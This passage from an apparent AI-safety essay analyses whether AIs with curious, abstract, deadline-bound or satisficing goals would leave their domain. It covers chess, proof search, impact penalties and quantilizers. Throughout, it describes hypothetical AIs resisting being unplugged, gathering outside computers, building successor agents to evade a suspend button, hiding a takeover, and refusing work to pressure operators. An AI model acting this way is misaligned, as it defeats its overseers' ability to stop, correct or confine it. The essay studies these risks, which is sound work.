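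In reply, the blogger Scott Alexander argued mainly that finding something interesting is different from wanting it to do well (*Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, Astral Codex Ten, 2023). Scientists' curiosity about fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer to compare them with the other half. It might learn more efficiently by scanning people and simulating them than by leaving society intact. It might also lose interest, just as researchers who built colonies of happy rats moved on to other experiments once they had seen what happened.

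The theory of knowledge-seeking agents supports Alexander on the last point. Any environment, including human society, loses its value to such an agent as the agent comes to understand it. Society might take much longer to understand than a grid of tiles, and until then the AI would have some reason to keep it going. But the AI would choose the most informative experiments, and its goal would give it no reason to avoid harmful ones.

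Alexander also doubts that anyone could reliably build a maximally curious AI. Rewarding behavior that looked curious could lead to goal misgeneralisation. For example, the AI might explore ruined cities and distant moons because it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once it was powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system, because it could know everything about an empty solar system. If it had learned to value complexity, it might replace people with random noise.

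Expected information gain avoids the problem with noise, and an agent maximising it would lose information by destroying things before studying them. So a precise definition of curiosity can rule out some of Alexander's examples. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, call for more work on turning aims such as curiosity and surprise into objectives that a computer could calculate. But developers would still have to get the AI to adopt the goal they had defined. The blog post *maximal curiousity is not useful* argues that this would be about as hard as giving an AI human values.

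Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and tell it to stop if it began harming people, whereas nobody could count on stopping an AI that cared only about satisfying its curiosity.

Musk's argument is about how an AI would treat people, not whether it would stay in an offline domain. If he is right that people are unusually interesting, a maximally curious AI that had finished reading its library would have an especially strong reason to leave the domain, since people are outside it.

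## Goals that refer only to an abstract domain

A maximally curious AI would have reason to leave its domain because its goal is about the world. Developers could instead choose a goal about something that is not in the world, such as chess or the theorems of arithmetic. Acquiring more computers cannot change whether a move is checkmate, but finding and playing the move still takes computers. The case for abstract goals depends on distinguishing these two facts.

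### Omohundro's chess robot

*Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) describes a chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Being unplugged would stop it from winning more games, so it has reason to prevent that. If its roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, it has reason to stop the roboticist permanently. It also has reason to rob banks to pay for chess books and lessons. It would even resist an attempt to make it value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Its goal gives it no reason to avoid any of this behavior, which Omohundro compares to that of "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess".

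Omohundro (2016) argues in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that an agent whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it won't play any chess once it is turned off. He chose chess because it seems harmless, and he thinks the same logic applies to almost any simple goal, except "perverse" ones such as turning oneself off.

"Play good chess" is ambiguous, so the conditional is less certain than it sounds. The goal could mean that the robot should bring about a lot of good chess, in which case a robot that is off is failing. It could also mean that the robot should choose a good move whenever it has a turn. A robot that is off never has a turn, so it isn't failing by this standard. The 2013 version removes the ambiguity by counting games won, and that count can always be higher.

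In his 2008 talk, Omohundro explained why he preferred goals about real games. A robot whose goal is the highest possible number in its internal win counter could change the number without playing at all. He pointed out that this problem disappears if the designer states the goal in terms of what should happen in the world. But a robot whose goal is to win real games also has a use for real electricity, opponents and computers.

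### Broersen's objection

Chess programs have played better than any human for more than twenty years, and none of them has taken resources from the outside world. Jan Broersen offered an explanation for this in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"*, a 2018 post on the blog of Responsible Intelligent Systems, a research project at Utrecht University.

Broersen doubts that chess programs have goals at all. He thinks the goals belong to the people who decide what a program searches through and how, whether the program uses neural networks or hand-written rules. But he accepts that it can be useful to talk as if programs had goals, and his main objection still applies if we do. He argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only within its search space, the set of possibilities its designers gave it to consider. Stealing a computer is not one of those possibilities, and more computing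 power would only let the program search further within the game.

Broersen argues that it begs the question to assume that designers have extended the search space to include actions outside the game. A program that can consider such actions may well find the harmful ones that Omohundro describes, but only because somebody made them available. Broersen gives the example of a military drone that can identify and kill combatants. He says that anyone who teaches it chess should not be surprised if it kills its opponent.

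This reply concedes a lot, because Omohundro's robot acts in the world and so is much more like the drone than like an ordinary chess program, and the two authors seem to agree about the drone. They still disagree about which of these machines future AI systems will resemble. A research AI that writes programs, runs them and asks for data has a far larger search space than a chess program, and its developers would have made it large on purpose. Broersen doubts that anybody could manage a completely general search space, since it would be infinite in so many dimensions. But to have a reason to leave, an AI needs only a search space that includes leaving.

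His claim that a program cannot "by definition" step outside its search space is also most convincing when somebody has defined that space, as the designers of a chess engine do when they write down the legal moves. A language model that plays chess produces text, and nobody has written down what it may consider before producing it.

### Finding a winning move and winning games

Limiting the options an AI considers is different from limiting the standard it uses to choose among them. Let f(x, m) be 1 if move m wins from position x under the rules of chess, and 0 otherwise. A chess engine estimates something like f for each legal move and plays the move with the highest estimate. "Get a second computer" is not a legal move, so f is not defined for it.

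Omohundro's robot instead chooses the plan π with the highest expected number of wins, E[U | π], where U(w) is the number of games it wins if the history of the world is w. Its possible plans include getting a second computer, which would probably lead to more wins.

The goal "find a move that wins by the rules" concerns an abstract structure, while "bring it about that I win games" concerns the world. The difference can affect even a program that can only make legal moves. If it wanted to win as many games as possible over its lifetime, it might prefer a quick checkmate to a slow one, to leave time for another game. It might also lose on purpose to keep a weak opponent interested. The blog post *Chess bots do not have goals* points out that real chess bots do not seek out more games or bait weaker players into mistakes, although some of this would help them win.

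### A provable statement and a printed proof

The same distinction applies to mathematics. Whether a statement follows from the axioms does not depend on which computers exist or what they do. But a machine printing a proof is an event that happens at a particular time, if it happens at all, and outside computers can make it more likely.

Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if a certain statement is provable and 0 if it is not. The agent can't affect whether the statement is provable, so every plan has the same expected utility. It has no reason to leave its domain, but it also has no reason to look for a proof, so its developers would get no work from it.

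One way to get work from the agent is to give it the goal of printing a proof. This goal is about the world, even though the theorem is abstract. Like the AI in the Riemann hypothesis story, the agent then has reason to leave if outside computers would improve its chances enough to justify the risk.

The other way is to build a search routine that does not choose between plans. It generates possible steps in a proof, scores them, and continues until a checking program accepts the result or time runs out. Outside computers would help this routine as much as they would help the agent. But the routine compares only steps in a proof, so the usefulness of outside computers cannot affect what it does, and premise 4 of the argument for leaving is false. An abstract standard of success therefore removes the reason to leave, but not the reason to work, when the AI applies it to candidate answers and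 not to its own future.

A search routine might not be able to reach superhuman ability in mathematics as a whole. In a 2021 conversation with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested that an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than people without having goals about real-world outcomes. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was underestimating how much theorem-proving has in common with other reasoning, since people do mathematics with abilities they also use to make tools and deal with each other. He compared this to training a system to drive red cars, which would bring it very close to being able to drive blue ones even if it never did.

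Yudkowsky also pointed out that mathematicians constantly pursue goals, since they prove smaller results on the way to larger ones. He thought that a mathematical AI would need an outer framework to direct its search, as AlphaZero has. But he also thought this framework might be powerful enough without being able to reflect on itself, so he found it plausible that a superhuman theorem prover could exist without being an agent. The worrying subgoals are physical ones, such as getting more memory. Proving a lemma is not worrying, because a lemma is an abstract object like the theorem, and a routine can search for both in the same way.

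### Can science be like chess?

Most of the research that people want from AI is not pure mathematics. In a 2024 discussion of Barnett and Gillen's report *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe*, a commenter called simon argued that science could be more like chess than the report assumed. An AI could learn to produce good scientific ideas without choosing them for their effects on the world. Somebody might later build a fusion reactor from the AI's design, but the AI would not have produced the design for that purpose. On this view, an AI that can design a fusion rocket from general principles is probably not dangerous, whereas one that can build the rocket is dangerous unless its developers take unusual precautions.

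Barnett replied that science usually involves contact with reality, since researchers take measurements, run experiments and use the results to plan new ones. He did not think existing simulations were good enough to produce a working fusion rocket without such work. He also argued that "scientific value" is not a precise mathematical quantity, because people judge research by how well it serves their aims and whether they find it convincing. An AI that does well by their standards therefore has to understand people. Yudkowsky had given Ngo similar reasons for thinking science more dangerous than mathematics, adding that inventing an experiment is itself a search for actions with particular effects.

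This persuaded simon that a fully automated scientist would be dangerous, but not that an assistant which only thought up theories would be. The argument for the assistant was that if a problem can be solved without predicting the world's future and choosing outputs for their effects on it, training should produce an AI that solves it that way, because that is simpler. The AI would then ignore its effects on the world even if nobody had tried to make it do so.

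Gillen accepted that this could work for chess and formal proof, because people can write down exactly what counts as a solution without mentioning the future. He denied that it would work for useful science, where developers can describe something like a cure for cancer only by its results. Another definition might exist, but the developers do not know it, and he expected it to be complicated. An AI also could not recognise a good rocket design without considering what would happen to the metal.

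The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. Barnett and Gillen never claimed that a safe scientific AI was logically impossible, and simon warned that developers would have to avoid rewarding real-world effects. They still disagree about how many useful problems are like chess, which comes with a complete definition of success. simon's argument from simplicity is good for problems of this kind. It is weaker when the only known test of an answer is to try it and see what happens, because an AI that ignores the future has no other standard to learn.

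### Judging a design in a hypothetical world

Gillen suggested one way engineering might still resemble chess. The AI could judge a rocket by how well it would work if hypothetical people built it in a hypothetical universe, one similar enough to the real universe for the design to be useful. The AI would care only about the hypothetical rocket, so it wouldn't matter to the AI whether anybody built a real one. simon agreed that this was more or less the idea, at least for engineering.

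The proposal replaces the rules of chess with a simulation. A design's score depends only on the design and the simulated world, neither of which changes if the AI escapes. An AI that only used the score to compare designs would have no reason to leave. If its goal were to print a high-scoring design, it would benefit from more computing power, just like the agent that wants to print a proof.

Gillen doubted that training would favour a hypothetical standard over a real one. He thought describing an imaginary universe in enough detail to test a rocket would be as complex as describing the real one. He also thought it mattered more whether an AI could deal with unforeseen obstacles, because its usefulness depends mainly on that. A fixed simulation includes only the obstacles its builders thought of or that follow from the physics they put in.

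Adding more obstacles would make the simulation more realistic but would also introduce risks. simon advised against including details such as political opponents who might obstruct construction. An AI that had to get a design past simulated opponents might find one that manipulated them, and that design could work on real people too. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* raises a related worry about AI systems that only output plans, because it is hard to specify a search for powerful plans that excludes the deadly ones. An AI with no reason to leave its domain could therefore still produce a harmful plan that people then carried out.

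### Five systems

The distinction gives different results for five kinds of AI.

| System | What counts as success | Reason to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | A winning move under the rules | None |
| Proof searcher | A proof that a checking program accepts | None, if it compares only steps in a proof |
| Proof searcher that studies its own hardware | The same | Yes, if it can consider getting more hardware |
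| Fusion rocket designer | A rocket that works, in a simulation or in reality | Little or none if the simulation is the test, a strong one if reality is |
| Cancer researcher | Patients who recover | Yes, if the domain lacks something it needs |

People agree that chess engines are safe but disagree about why. In the discussion of *Chess bots do not have goals*, a staff member at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute attributed their safety to their small range of outputs. No known chess position has more than 218 legal moves, so a person could check them all for danger. If a language model chooses from 50,000 tokens at each step, it can produce about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different texts of 1,000 tokens, which nobody could check. The post's author gave more weight to the engines' narrow training, and argued that a language model trained to play chess might become good at it without acquiring any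 desire to win.

Proof searchers help test these explanations because their training can be narrow even though they could produce an unlimited number of proofs. The staff member guessed that the vast majority of theorem provers would be basically safe even under strong optimisation, but could imagine ways of building an unsafe one. This view fits the distinction between comparing steps and comparing plans better than it fits a rule based only on the number of outputs.

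Barnett and Gillen list the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem as an example of large-scale science, alongside the Apollo program and the Human Genome Project. But the Apollo program had to land people on the Moon to succeed, whereas a proof can be checked by a program on the same machine that found it. An AI can therefore need great persistence and ingenuity to reach a result, but nothing outside its domain.

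A later commenter on the report called it a mistake to focus on the danger of AI systems doing novel science, because the AI systems behind the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 appeared to behave well. Their behavior counts against the view that any AI capable of such a proof will try to take over. It is not evidence that abstract goals kept Claude well behaved, because Claude is a general system that already knows about the outside world.

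A proof searcher that studies its own hardware is harder to classify. simon excluded mathematics about the AI itself from the argument that mathematical training is safe, because the AI is part of the real world. Studying a formal description of a processor is still mathematics, but the AI is no longer doing only mathematics once it uses what it learns to decide how its machine should run. Suppose it finds that rearranging its memory would let it check 20% more steps an hour. It now has a model of a physical object and a reason to prefer one physical arrangement to another. If a second processor would double its speed, it has the same reason to get one. An AI that can choose only from a fixed list of memory settings will never reach that conclusion, but one that can propose its own improvements might. This is one reason self-modification makes abstract goals less reliable.

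The rocket designer's choice depends on how it judges designs. Suppose design A has a 95% chance of working and design B has a 90% chance, but officials have a 50% chance of funding A and a 90% chance of funding B. An AI that considers only whether the rocket would work chooses A, while an AI that wants a working rocket to exist chooses B, because B's overall chance is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, compared with 0.5 × 0.95, or 47.5%, for A. The second AI could raise the chance to 95% if it could make the officials fund A, so it has a reason to influence people that the first lacks, even though both have the same knowledge of rockets.

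The cancer researcher has the clearest reason to leave. No simulated patient is accurate enough to replace real ones, and improving the simulation requires real-world experiments. Developers could have an AI propose theories and people test them. Yudkowsky considered a version of this in which an AI only interprets observations it had no part in causing, such as results from a particle collider. He called it "more dangerous than math but maybe less dangerous than active science". He worried that training might still produce an AI that planned experiments, if that were a simple way to solve the problem.

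### Training on mathematics alone

Developers might try to make a proof searcher safer by training it only on mathematics, so that it never learns about anything else. The axioms of arithmetic do not imply that people or computers exist, so an AI cannot deduce from them whether it is running in a laboratory, or anywhere at all, however long it reasons.

The AI could still find evidence of the outside world in mathematics textbooks, which, as Barnett pointed out, people write and fill with examples from ordinary life. Developers could avoid textbooks by having the AI generate its own problems and check its own proofs, much as AlphaZero learned by playing against itself. But if people then chose the problems they wanted solved, their choices would carry some information about them.

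A capable reasoner would not need much evidence to suspect that somebody outside is choosing its problems. Suppose an AI starts out thinking there is a one-in-a-million chance of this, and each problem it sees is twice as likely if it is true. After 20 problems the AI should think it about as likely as not, and after 30 the odds in its favour would be about 1,000 to 1. This assumes that the AI has such a hypothesis to begin with and that each problem is independent evidence for it. A program that only scores steps in a proof has no hypotheses about where its problems come from.

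Training might also discourage such hypotheses from forming. simon argued that a network trained only on chess will never consider anything outside the game, however large it is, because doing so takes up capacity it could have used for chess. *Chess bots do not have goals* makes the same argument. Barnett thought chess programs lack goals about the world because they are "too dumb", so on his account a more capable system might acquire them. For a closed game, the argument from wasted capacity is better than Barnett's, since thinking about the outside would never improve a move. It is weaker if training rewards the AI for using its machine efficiently, because knowledge of the machine would then be worth the capacity it takes up. In a very large network, a little wasted capacity might also reduce performance too little for training to remove it.

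Barnett thought that an AI that discovered the outside world could start to want things there. He compared it to people discovering that they live in a simulation, who could easily acquire goals outside it, most obviously to make sure that nobody switched the simulation off. In reply, simon said that knowing about the real world does not by itself give an AI goals about it.

Barnett's example supports simon's point. The people in the simulation want to stop the simulators because they already want to go on living. The discovery gives them a new way to do that, but people who did not mind being switched off would have no reason to stop the simulators. Similarly, learning about outside computers would give a new option to an AI whose goal is to print as many proofs as possible, but would make no difference to a routine that compares only steps in a proof. Keeping an AI ignorant of the world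 therefore mainly protects developers who built the first kind of system when they meant to build the second.

Developers might not notice if a system learned a goal that extends beyond the abstract domain. Two systems that find the same proofs in training could act differently when given an opportunity that training never offered. *Chess bots do not have goals* observes that many different goals look like "trying to win" when the only choices are legal moves, and argues that few of them would still look like that in the real world. This is a reason to doubt that a chess program would turn into Omohundro's robot. But good moves alone do not show which of these goals a system has, so they cannot show that its goal is abstract. Goal misgeneralisation could produce a real-world goal where an abstract one was intended, or the reverse.

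Developers have not needed mathematics-only systems to get new mathematics. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) reports that in May 2026 one of OpenAI's most advanced general models disproved the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that mathematicians had worked on for about 80 years. General models learn about computers, companies and people before anyone asks them for a proof. If developers confined one to a mathematical library, they could not assume it was unaware of the world outside.

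## Goals with a limit or a stopping point

An AI that knew about the outside world might still have no use for it if its task had an end. A developer could replace "discover as much as possible" with "solve this problem, then stop". Once the AI had solved the problem, more computers would seem to offer it nothing. Bostrom thinks this is too hopeful, because an AI can finish a task without ever being certain that it has.

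### The over-checking argument

Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. It would keep making them after reaching a million, because its sensors or memory could be wrong about the count. Bostrom writes that a sensible AI "would never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed (quoted in John Danaher's 2014 commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies).

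Asking the AI for exactly a million paperclips doesn't solve the problem. It would stop making paperclips, but it could count them again, inspect each one for defects, and build an enormous computer to look for obscure ways it might have gone wrong. *Superintelligence 12*, from the reading group on Bostrom's book, gives a version of this example with only ten paperclips.

Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, uses a scene from the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. Soares supposes that Mickey has programmed the broom to maximise its expected score, and that a full cauldron earns the maximum, so extra buckets earn no extra points. But if the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it will use any spare resources to become slightly surer. It might keep fetching water in case the cauldron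 has a leak, or in case "full" means slightly above the brim.

Mickey wanted the broom to fill the cauldron without trying too hard, but the broom's score includes no limit on effort. Soares adds that limiting a system's overall goal may not be enough. A system with a limited task could contain a part that optimises something without limit, such as memory use, and its developers might not notice.

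### What another check is worth

Suppose a full cauldron is worth 1 to the broom and an unfilled one 0. Extra resources that raise the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% are then worth 0.0009. Suppose each further check also removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt.

| Check | Chance of success afterwards | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|
| First | 99.99% | 0.0009 |
| Second | 99.999% | 0.00009 |
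| Third | 99.9999% | 0.000009 |

A broom that loses nothing by acting will go on checking forever. But if each check lowers its score by 0.00001, it will stop after two. If a check lowers its score by more than 0.0009, it won't make any. All the checks together can never add more than 0.001 to its score, however many resources the broom collects, so a single loss above 0.001 would deter it from taking over the planet to make sure.

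The broom's score depends on the water in the cauldron, so its confidence has no value in itself. Checking the cauldron again is useful only if the broom can add water when it finds too little. An agent that could no longer correct its mistakes would therefore have no reason to check for them.

Risk can give an AI a reason to stay, as in Carlsmith's example of the AI that might lose its paperclip by trying to take over the world. But risk deters the AI only if a failed attempt would endanger what it has achieved. If an AI has already printed a proof, and cares only about having done so, its operators can delete it without undoing its success. Staying and failing to leave are then both worth 0.999 to the AI, while leaving successfully is worth 0.9999, so any chance of success is reason enough to try.

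A recurring task would give the AI something to lose. Suppose it has to produce one proof a year for ten years, and each proof is worth 1. After the first proof, a 1% risk of losing the other nine lowers the expected total by 0.09, which is 100 times the value of the extra check. But a recurring task also gives the AI a reason to keep itself running for ten years and to prevent anybody from interfering.

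### Putting a price on action

Developers could instead build a penalty into the goal, for example by subtracting a small amount, λ, for every hour of computing the AI uses. Suppose a correct proof scores 1, and the AI needs 1,000 hours to reach a 99.9% chance of having one and another 100 hours of checking to reach 99.99%. The proof is worth attempting if 1,000λ is less than 0.999, and the extra checking is not worth doing if 100λ is more than 0.0009. Any λ between 0.000009 and 0.000999 would therefore lead the AI to attempt the proof and stop after 1,000 hours. The largest λ that works is about 100 times the smallest, so the developers would not need to set it precisely.

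That margin depends on counting all the computing the AI uses. Suppose the AI could use one hour on its own machine to start the same check on outside computers, and the meter recorded only that hour. The penalty per hour would then have to be above 0.0009 to deter the AI from doing this, but below 0.000999 for it to attempt the proof at all. If the AI could use outside computers slightly more efficiently, no penalty would meet both conditions.

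Soares describes a similar loophole in an attempt to give the broom a suspend button. The broom might obey by suspending itself, but only after building a second agent to keep filling the cauldron. A penalty on the AI's actions therefore has to cover whatever it causes other machines and people to do. One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 12* proposed limiting the energy used or matter moved by all activity under the AI's control. "Under its control" is hard to define. If mathematicians use a month of computer time to check the AI's proof, the AI caused that work, but its developers presumably wanted it done.

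Another reader thought the difficulty was exaggerated, because the developers could tell the AI to make ten paperclips, then do nothing and not prevent the world from going on as usual. The reader argued that an AI that couldn't understand the second half of that instruction wouldn't understand the first half either. This is a good reply if the AI tries to follow instructions as people mean them, but it is less useful if developers have to write the goal as a formula, or if training gives the AI a goal that only resembles the instruction.

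### Accepting "good enough"

Economists use "satisficing" to mean accepting a good enough option instead of looking for the best. One way to build a satisficing AI is to widen the target, so that any number of paperclips between 999,000 and 1,001,000 is equally good. Bostrom points out that this doesn't solve the problem, since the AI can still doubt that the number it has made is in that range.

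The other way is to change how the AI chooses a plan. It could stop searching as soon as it found one with, say, a 95% chance of success. It would then have no reason to raise 95% to 99%. Bostrom objects that the first plan it finds might not be sensible. If the first plan it considered was to do everything possible to maximise the chance of success, the AI would carry it out, because the rule sets only a minimum chance of success and doesn't exclude plans that are far too ambitious.

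The order of the search would therefore matter a great deal for a confined AI. If it first examined plans that used only its own machine, and one of them had a 96% chance of success, it would never consider leaving. If the best of them had a 60% chance, it would go on to consider other plans. The safeguard would fail if the problem was too hard to solve reliably inside the domain, and developers usually don't know in advance how hard an unsolved problem is.

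Danaher was unsure what to make of Bostrom's replies, because they depend on possibilities that seem far-fetched but might be likely for a sufficiently advanced AI. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 12*, one reader objected more firmly, calling maximising an unrealistic model of any mind. Following the economist Herbert Simon, this reader said that people have many goals, settle for adequate solutions and move on, because looking for the best one takes too long. Someone else replied that natural selection made human minds untidy, and that a programmer who understood how to build a mind could give it a single utility function. This reply shows that a maximiser is possible, but not that developers would end up building one.

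### Deadlines

A deadline removes the AI's reason to check its work afterwards. If its goal is to deliver a proof by noon on Friday, nothing it does on Friday afternoon can affect whether it succeeded. A goal to do something "as soon as possible" leaves that reason in place. Gallow's AI that has to fetch milk as soon as possible would be irrational to gather resources on the way to the shop, but it could gather them afterwards to check that it had really delivered milk, and to deliver more if it hadn't. If it had to fetch the milk within ten minutes, nothing it did after that time could help. It might still doubt its clock, but acting would help only if the true deadline hadn't passed.

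The main difficulty with a deadline is that the AI may still have reason to leave before it arrives. Suppose an AI working on its own machine has an 85% chance of finding a proof within a year, and outside computers would raise this to 95%. If a failed attempt to leave would end the work, an attempt makes sense only if the chance of getting out is above about 89%. Now suppose the AI has only a week, with a 20% chance of finding the proof on its own machine and a 90% chance with outside computers. The threshold falls to about 22%. A tighter deadline can therefore strengthen the reason to leave, unless it is so tight that the AI has no time to obtain and use the computers.

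Deadlines also exclude some of the most valuable work. An AI that cares only about this week has no reason to begin a five-year experiment unless people reward it this week for starting. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, favours training that ignores outcomes beyond a limited horizon, because this avoids encouraging long-range plans and doesn't reduce performance on shorter ones. One version is to give an agent all its reward within a single episode of work.

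### Penalties for side effects

A more direct approach is to penalise the AI for changing the world. Stuart Armstrong works through an example in *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013), in which an AI is put in a box with tools for making a paperclip. He assumes that the AI could easily get out and spread across the universe, so the penalty is meant to keep it from wanting to.

The AI maximises U − R. U is 1 if at least one paperclip gets made and 0 otherwise, and R is a penalty for affecting the future. To define R, Armstrong has the AI write a program for a second AI, which will do the actual work. Half an hour later, a random event X decides whether anybody runs the program. If X = 1 they run it, and if X = 0 nothing happens. A bomb destroys everything in the box after an hour. For each possible state w of the world after the explosion, the AI compares

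|P(w | X = 1) − P(w | X = 0)|,

and R is a weighted sum of these differences. If the future looks the same whether or not the second AI runs, R is 0.

The AI then has three options. A program that does nothing scores 0. A program that makes a paperclip and little else scores nearly 1, since the explosion destroys the paperclip. A program that takes over the universe to make sure of the paperclip gains slightly more U but should receive a large penalty.

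One difficulty is how much weight the penalty R should have. Armstrong assumes that the AI cannot trace the consequences of small events through chaotic systems. A more capable AI would foresee more effects from making even one paperclip, so the penalty would rise and doing nothing would look better. Armstrong regards this as a safety feature, but an AI that always did nothing would be useless. Its operators would be tempted to reduce the weight, and a clever AI might refuse to work to make them reduce it.

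The definition may also fail to separate small effects from large ones. If an AI could predict the future in enough detail, it might find that printing one page would alter almost everything that happened later. Printing the page would then bring R close to its maximum, and taking over the world could add little more. A commenter raised the opposite problem, that a small probability of an enormous catastrophe might barely change R.

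The most serious objection is that useful work is meant to have effects. A proof, for example, changes what the mathematicians who read it do next. Nobody observes the paperclip in Armstrong's example, and Armstrong left for later the question of how to get anything useful out of the AI. Another commenter pointed out that an AI might produce what people asked for and then carefully take over the world to hide that it had done so, so that nobody would act on it. Armstrong replied that R measures differences the AI itself can detect, so R would have to include the takeover whether or not people noticed. The commenter answered that the AI would accept the takeover if doing so kept R low enough. A heavier penalty would prevent this, but it might also prevent the AI from making the paperclip.

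### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different design, the quantilizer, to stop an AI from choosing extreme plans. A quantilizer starts with a probability distribution over ordinary actions, such as those a person might take in the same situation. It ranks these actions by how well they would serve its goal, then picks at random from the best fraction q. With q = 0.01, it picks from the best 1%.

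The value of this is a guarantee about harm. Let γ(a) be the probability that ordinary behavior includes action a, and let c(a) be the harm that the action would do. Restricting the choice to the best fraction q can multiply the probability of any action by at most 1/q, so

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)c(a).

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer does at most 100 times as much harm, on average, as ordinary behavior would. If one ordinary action in a million is an attempt to leave the domain, a quantilizer would make such an attempt at most once in 10,000 decisions on average. This limit holds even if the developers don't know which actions are harmful.

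*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to choosing from a heap of apples with one rotten apple. If the heap contains 10,000 apples, picking at random from the 100 that look best gives at most a 1% chance of getting the rotten one. An agent that always took the best-looking apple could get the rotten one every time if rot made apples shine.

Quantilizing also addresses an old objection to satisficing. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that an agent that wants an adequate result might build a maximizer to get it, since maximizing is a very effective way to reach a threshold. A quantilizer would be unlikely to do this if building a maximizer is bizarre by the standards of ordinary behavior.

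The guarantee depends on those standards. *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. A distribution based on human actions would include whatever people do in the same circumstances, and a person locked in a room with a difficult problem might often ask for help or go out to find some. If 1 in 50 ordinary actions were an attempt to leave, the guarantee with q = 0.01 would be worthless, because all of the best 1% of actions could be attempts to leave.

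The guarantee also applies to each decision separately. An AI with a one-in-10,000 chance of trying to leave at each decision has about a 63% chance of trying at least once in 10,000 decisions. MIRI acknowledged that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* later extended the idea to sequences of decisions, assuming that costs are independent, and gave a reasonably fast algorithm for calculating the policy.

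In *When to use quantilization*, Ryan Carey notes that the guarantee also requires that the effects missing from the AI's stated goal can only be bad. Suppose half of ordinary actions do 100 units of hidden good and the other half do 100 units of hidden harm. The average hidden effect of ordinary behavior is then zero, but the 1% of actions the AI ranks highest might all be harmful. Carey finds that if hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only imitating ordinary behavior gives any guarantee. Carey thought it an open question whether any important task met the conditions.

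For a discovery objective, the greatest problem is that the arithmetic that limits harm also limits success. If one ordinary attempt in a billion would prove a hard theorem, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10-million chance of proving it. Developers could reduce q to one in a billion, but the limit on harm would then be a billion times the harm of ordinary behavior. Breaking the work into easy steps would help but would require many more decisions. The reference entry *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* gives a similarly pessimistic assessment of making agents optimize less strongly. It accepts that finding a way to cheat usually takes more optimization than doing the task properly, but predicts that the method would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile.

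### One insatiable preference

These remedies assume that developers can choose the AI's goal. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce many preferences that nobody chose. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that such an AI would almost certainly want more, even if most of its preferences were easy to satisfy.

They compare a person's desire for oxygen with the desire to improve the world. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but nobody on land stockpiles ever more oxygen. Someone who wants to improve the world can always do more. A person with both desires is insatiable overall, because once they have enough oxygen, they can still use every spare resource to improve the world. An AI with a thousand preferences would be insatiable if just one of them were like this. It could also be insatiable because it is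 never certain that it has achieved something, or because it wants to protect something forever. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one car red could spend more energy confirming the color and defending the car.

Insatiable preferences can still be weak. Suppose an AI with n computers values its situation at 1 − 1/n. It always wants another computer, but once it has 100, its situation is worth 0.99, and all the other computers in the world could add no more than 0.01. If a failed attempt to leave were worth 0, the AI would need at least a 99% chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile.

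The more preferences an AI has, the more likely it is that one is insatiable, but also that one counts against leaving. Thorstad's unwillingness to rob a bank is a preference of the second kind. Yudkowsky and Soares show that satisfying most of an AI's preferences is not enough to make it content. To conclude that it would leave, they would also have to show that none of its other preferences outweighed its remaining desire for resources. They expect this because they think nobody knows how to reliably give an AI a chosen preference, which is a claim about training more than about insatiability.

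### A lazy superintelligence

An AI that disliked effort might not bother to leave. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, also from the supplement, that a very lazy person would be glad to have a hard-working servant do everything from then on, and a lazy AI might likewise build an AI that was not lazy. The first AI wouldn't even have to hate work, because building a more diligent AI might be as easy as doing the job itself.

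They add that laziness restrains an agent less as it becomes more capable, because the same effort achieves more. People who say they have no great ambitions might still wipe out malaria if a reliable genie offered to do it. A superintelligence might need very little effort to leave its domain.

A developer could train an AI to dislike delegating as well as working. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a large international project that penalised an AI for doing more than a task required. They predict that the AI would learn only a superficial habit, which would not last once people had pushed it hard enough to cure cancer or it had begun to modify itself. Their main reason is that a mind that pushes the world in some direction is simpler than one that pushes only a little and avoids building anything that pushes harder. They also expect companies to prefer persistent agents because they are more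 profitable.

The servant argument is convincing against an AI that dislikes only its own exertion, but it does not apply to one that dislikes everything done on its behalf, which would include the servant's work. The argument from simplicity is a prediction about what training produces, and it comes without an experiment to test it.

### Satisfying cheap preferences

If an AI has unintended preferences, developers might be able to satisfy some of them with few resources. Bostrom's 2014 book includes an early version of this idea, in which an AI values secret codes that it cannot forge and its operators hand them over one at a time. The first code gives the AI 99% of all the utility it could ever have, the second gives it 99% of the remainder, and so on. Such an AI would have little reason to risk the next code for the sake of many later ones. Bostrom worried mainly that the AI might not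 trust its operators to keep delivering the codes, and might think it safer to seize them.

In its 2026 proposal, Redwood Research applies similar reasoning to preferences that training might produce by accident, such as a desire for high scores. It compares them to hunger. Wanting food does not make someone dangerous, but most people would lie or steal if they had no other way to eat.

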